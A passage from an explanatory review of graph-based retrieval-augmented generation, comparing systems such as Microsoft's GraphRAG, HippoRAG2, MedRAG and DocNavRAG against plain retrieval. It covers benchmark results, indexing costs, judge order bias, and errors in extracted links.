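Building a graph also takes much longer. Preparing the MultiHop-RAG documents took 135 seconds for plain retrieval and 5,560 seconds for Microsoft's system, though its local search answered queries slightly faster than plain retrieval. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, HippoRAG2 used 184.5 million language-model tokens to build its graphs, while plain retrieval used only cheaper embedding tokens at that stage. HippoRAG2 scored higher than plain retrieval on questions about several documents (40.3 against 35.1) but lower on questions about one (33.8 against 37.5).

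The two approaches often succeed on different questions. For 13.6% of the questions in MultiHop-RAG, only local search gave a correct answer, and for another 11.6%, only plain retrieval did. Giving the 70-billion-parameter model the results of both searches improved on the better method by 6.4%. Having a model choose one method for each question takes less computation but gained only 1.1%.

### Judging summaries of a collection

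Microsoft's researchers originally reported that global search beat plain retrieval on broad questions, as judged by a language model. Han and colleagues found that the order in which such judges read two summaries can strongly influence their verdicts. On one set of meeting transcripts, GPT-4o judged the summary from local search more comprehensive than the one from plain retrieval 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other.

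Averaging the two orders removes most of this bias. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, global search then won 3% of comparisons for comprehensiveness on the transcripts and 8% on a set of stories. For diversity, meaning how broad a view the summary gives, it won 57% and 54%. But most of these questions were about particular people or events, so the test provides little evidence of how global search performs on the broad questions it was designed for.

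### Results on novels and cancer guidelines

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, argue that ordinary multi-hop questions are too simple to show what graphs can do. Their benchmark has four levels of difficulty and covers two collections: novels from before the twentieth century and the cancer-treatment guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network in the US. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on the novels and on the guidelines:

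| Task | Plain RAG with reranking | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 60.9 / 64.7 | 60.1 / 66.3 | 49.3 / 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 / 58.6 | 53.4 / 62.0 | 50.9 / 47.0 |
| Summarising | 51.3 / 65.8 | 64.1 / 63.1 | 64.4 / 41.9 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 / 60.6 | 48.3 / 68.1 | 39.1 / 53.1 |

HippoRAG2 beat plain retrieval by more than ten points at reasoning about the novels, but by only about three points on the guidelines. Microsoft's system did worse than plain retrieval on every guideline task. A guideline states most of its recommendations directly under clear headings, which may leave less for a graph to add.

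The benchmark may favour graphs, because Xiang and colleagues generated its questions from entities and relations they had extracted from the texts. Such questions are likely to depend on links that another extraction program can also find.

Summaries based on graph retrieval left out more of the relevant facts than those based on plain retrieval. Plain retrieval's summaries covered 83.6% of the relevant evidence for the novels and 78.5% for the guidelines, while HippoRAG2's covered 70.8% and 46.1%. A doctor who needs a complete summary might prefer plain retrieval, even where HippoRAG2 has the higher accuracy score.

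Finding more evidence did not always lead to better answers. On reasoning questions about the novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the needed evidence, compared with 64.5% for plain retrieval, but its answers were less accurate, scoring 38.5 against plain retrieval's 42.9.

Prompts averaged about 900 tokens per question for plain retrieval and about 1,000 for HippoRAG2. For Microsoft's global search, the paper gives up to 40,000 tokens in its text but about 331,000 in its tables, so the exact length is uncertain, but it is at least dozens of times that of the other two methods.

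### Telling similar diseases apart

*MedRAG* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to help diagnose diseases with similar symptoms. It is unrelated to Xiong and colleagues' toolkit of the same name.

The graph has four levels: broad categories, subcategories, diseases, and features such as symptoms or the site of pain. A program takes the diseases and features from a hospital's patient records. A language model helps group similar diseases and adds features that distinguish the diseases within a group. According to *A Smart Multimodal Healthcare Copilot with Powerful LLM Reasoning* (2025), a later paper on the system, the model was GPT-4o.

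For a new patient, the system breaks the description into features and matches each one to the graph. Each match counts as a vote for the nearest subcategory. The system then retrieves the distinguishing features of every disease in the subcategory with the most votes, along with records of similar patients, and gives them to the language model. If the vote picks the wrong subcategory, the model receives features that distinguish between the wrong diseases.

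Zhao and colleagues tested the system on the records of 551 chronic pain patients at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore, covering 33 diagnoses. With Llama-3.1-8B, it gave the correct diagnosis in 66.0% of test cases, compared with 54.7% for the best of six other retrieval methods. These percentages match 35 and 29 correct diagnoses out of 53, so the difference is about six patients. On DDXPlus, a much larger set of artificial patients, its lead was only 1.2 percentage points.

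The graph improved specific diagnoses with all seven language models. GPT-4o's score rose from 60.4% to 73.2%. But GPT-3.5 became worse at choosing the broad category, and its score fell from 83.0% to 70.6%, perhaps because it could not handle so many fine distinctions.

The system can also suggest questions for the doctor to ask. It gives priority to questions about features linked to few diseases, because the answers rule out more possibilities. For example, "pain worsens while walking" is more informative than "pain in the lower back".

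A doctor can check a symptom against the patient record it came from, but the distinguishing features that GPT-4o added have no such record. A hospital should have a specialist confirm each feature and attach a source before relying on it.

### Finding the right troubleshooting guide

Pan, Ravva and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *TSG Suggester*, tested a graph for finding the right repair guide when a cloud service fails. They used 314 real incidents and 112 guides from 18 teams. Engineers describe an incident by its symptoms, while guides mostly describe the repair, so the two often share few words.

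Their system keeps each guide's own headings and has a language model describe the problem that each section solves. It also extracts a small graph of services, error codes and tools from every guide. The score for a guide combines two measures:

score = β × best section similarity + (1 − β) × entity overlap

β sets the balance between the two. The correct guide came first for 54.8% of incidents, compared with 46.2% for plain retrieval, a difference of 27 incidents. Adding entity overlap contributed 6.4 of the 8.6 points. Among the top five guides, the difference was only four incidents, so an engineer willing to look through five suggestions would gain little.

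The graph stores relations, but the score uses only the entities, so this result supports matching exact names, such as an error code that appears in only one guide, rather than following links. A builder could try a list of such names first, without extracting any relations.

### Missing links

A graph built one passage at a time misses relations whose evidence is spread over several passages. For example, one passage may state that "the Parent" owns Alder, while another defines "the Parent" as Corvid Holdings. Because the extraction model processes these passages separately, the graph may lack the link needed to answer the Alder question.

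Zhang and colleagues give an example from the novel *Voodoo Planet*. The question is where a medic called Tau confronts a man called Lumbrilo. One passage describes a swamp and others describe the fight. The graph recorded that Tau defeated Lumbrilo but did not link the fight to the swamp, and the system answered that the fight took place on a camping ground.

Checking every combination of passages would take too many model calls. The researchers instead trained a small neural network to recognise incomplete parts of a graph, using existing graphs with links and entities deleted as training examples. A language model then reads together the passages behind each part the network flags and proposes new triples, citing the passages that support them.

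The added links brought small gains. HippoRAG2's F1 score rose from 39.95 to 41.28 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, and from 32.72 to 33.81 on questions about books. When the researchers selected parts of the graph at random instead, the MuSiQue score stayed at 39.95.

### Wrong, merged and outdated links

Some extracted links are false. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check 4,000 of the links their method added. It judged that the cited passage supported 81.5% of them and that 84.4% were factually correct. At that accuracy, roughly 1,400 of the 8,901 links added for MuSiQue would be false. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the original links were wrong.

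Merging two entities by mistake can make an otherwise correct graph misleading. Suppose the system merges Corvid Holdings with Corvid Holding BV, a different company with its own director. In the random-walk example, the two directors would then both score 0.056, and the graph would not show which one directs Alder's owner. As with linked tables, matching on registration numbers avoids this.

Outdated links have a similar effect. If Corvid sold Alder to Dunlin last year and the graph keeps both ownership links, Ruth Hale and Owen Marsh each score 0.042. Each link needs a date, which the system has to check when it answers. The system should also remove links whose only source is a document that someone has corrected or withdrawn. The small separate graphs in Pan and colleagues' system make this easier, because an edit to one guide affects only that guide's graph.

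A system can check for contradictions as it builds the graph. *HVM-GraphRAG* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each new fact with accepted facts that share an entity. A language model decides whether any of them conflict, then rereads the source passages to resolve any conflict. Without this step, scores on three question sets fell by 1.7 to 3.4 points.

### Uneven gains on complex documents

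The same study, from July 2026, also found that graph methods do not reliably beat simple search on long documents with tables and images. All the methods used Qwen3-8B to write the answers. The first two columns give the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, and the third gives accuracy:

| Method | MMLongBench (mixed documents) | M3DocVQA (Wikipedia pages) | Qasper (scientific papers) |
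|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.3% | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| Dense retrieval | 16.5% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| RAPTOR | 21.3% | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| Microsoft, local | 7.7% | 23.7% | 35.9% |
| Microsoft, global | 5.3% | 20.2% | 24.0% |
| GraphRanker | 21.2% | 43.0% | 32.9% |
| BookRAG | 43.8% | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| HVM-GraphRAG | 54.1% | 63.0% | 66.1% |

RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries without extracting entities. GraphRanker is a version of HippoRAG for documents with images. Microsoft's system did worse than BM25 on all three sets, while BookRAG and HVM-GraphRAG did far better.

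He and colleagues suggest that unreliable links between the graph and the source text cause the poor results. But their own system's success comes mostly from parts other than its graph. When they removed the graph of concepts that guides its search, accuracy on Qasper fell from 66.1% to 59.1%, still 21 points above BM25. The system also keeps the documents' headings, processes tables and images separately, and adds passages from an ordinary search.

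### Storing links or searching better

Supporters of graphs argue that a system should store relations explicitly, because one search can then reach records that flat retrieval misses, and the system works out each link once rather than for every query. Others argue that an agent can find the same records by searching repeatedly, so few collections need a graph. A test to decide between these views has to give agents both a flat index and a graph index.

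Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, ran such a test with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of responses that contain the correct answer, using whichever of five graph methods did best on each set. The agent, called GraphSearch, breaks a question into parts and searches for each one:

| Questions | Plain, one search | Graph, one search | Plain, agent | Graph, agent |
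|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 19.0% | 46.7% | 38.2% | 58.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.5% | 62.6% | 47.4% | 79.9% |
| MuSiQue | 21.0% | 48.0% | 13.3% | 55.3% |
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 48.3% | 58.3% | 61.2% |

On the three multi-hop sets, the graphs led by an average of 27 points with one search, 32 with this agent, 22 with another agent, and 26 with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Repeated search therefore did not replace the graph in this study.

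The comparison may not be fair, however. The plain retriever searched all of Wikipedia as of 2018, and the paper does not make clear whether the graphs covered the same text. If they covered only the documents collected for each question set, they had far less irrelevant text to search. When Han and colleagues gave both methods the same documents, HippoRAG2 led plain retrieval on HotpotQA by only three points. The two studies used different models and scoring, but those differences are unlikely to explain why the gap was so much smaller.

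Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DocNavRAG*, gave every system the same source paragraphs. The plain column below shows the best of three ordinary search methods, and the graph column shows the best of HippoRAG, LightRAG and LinearRAG. A-RAG is an agent that searches plain text:

| Documents | Questions | Plain | Graph | A-RAG | DocNavRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing papers | 33 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
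| Scientific papers | 30 | 44.6 | 41.3 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Technical manuals | 88 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Government documents | 21 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 47.6 | 61.9 |

The graph methods did no better than plain search, and A-RAG did better than both on all four sets. IRCoT, an older agent that searches repeatedly, did worse than plain search on three of the four, so repeated searching was not enough by itself. A-RAG can also choose between search tools and decide what to read in full.

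DocNavRAG, the researchers' own system, is an agent that uses a different kind of graph. Most of its links come from the documents' structure, such as headings, reading order and citations. Other links join sections that mention the same entities or cover similar subjects. The agent can move from a chapter to a paragraph or from a paper to one it cites. It does not need a model to extract relations such as "owned by", so it avoids many of the errors described above.

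Its advantage over A-RAG depended on the language model running the agent. Xie and colleagues tried a weaker and a stronger model from each of three developers, and the average gain was smaller with the stronger one every time:

| Developer | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +6.6 points | +4.0 points |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | +4.1 points | −1.1 points |
| OpenAI | +2.7 points | −1.7 points |

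This is the best evidence that better search makes a graph less necessary, though the question sets are small. For example, the scores of A-RAG and DocNavRAG on the government documents differ by only three questions.

Most questions in these tests have one answer that takes a few steps to reach. The case for storing links is stronger when someone needs everything connected to a starting point, such as all the companies that Ruth Hale controls through any chain of owners. An agent may stop after finding six, while a program can follow every ownership link in the graph. The list will still be incomplete if the extraction model missed a link, so a company register is a safer source than a graph built from text.
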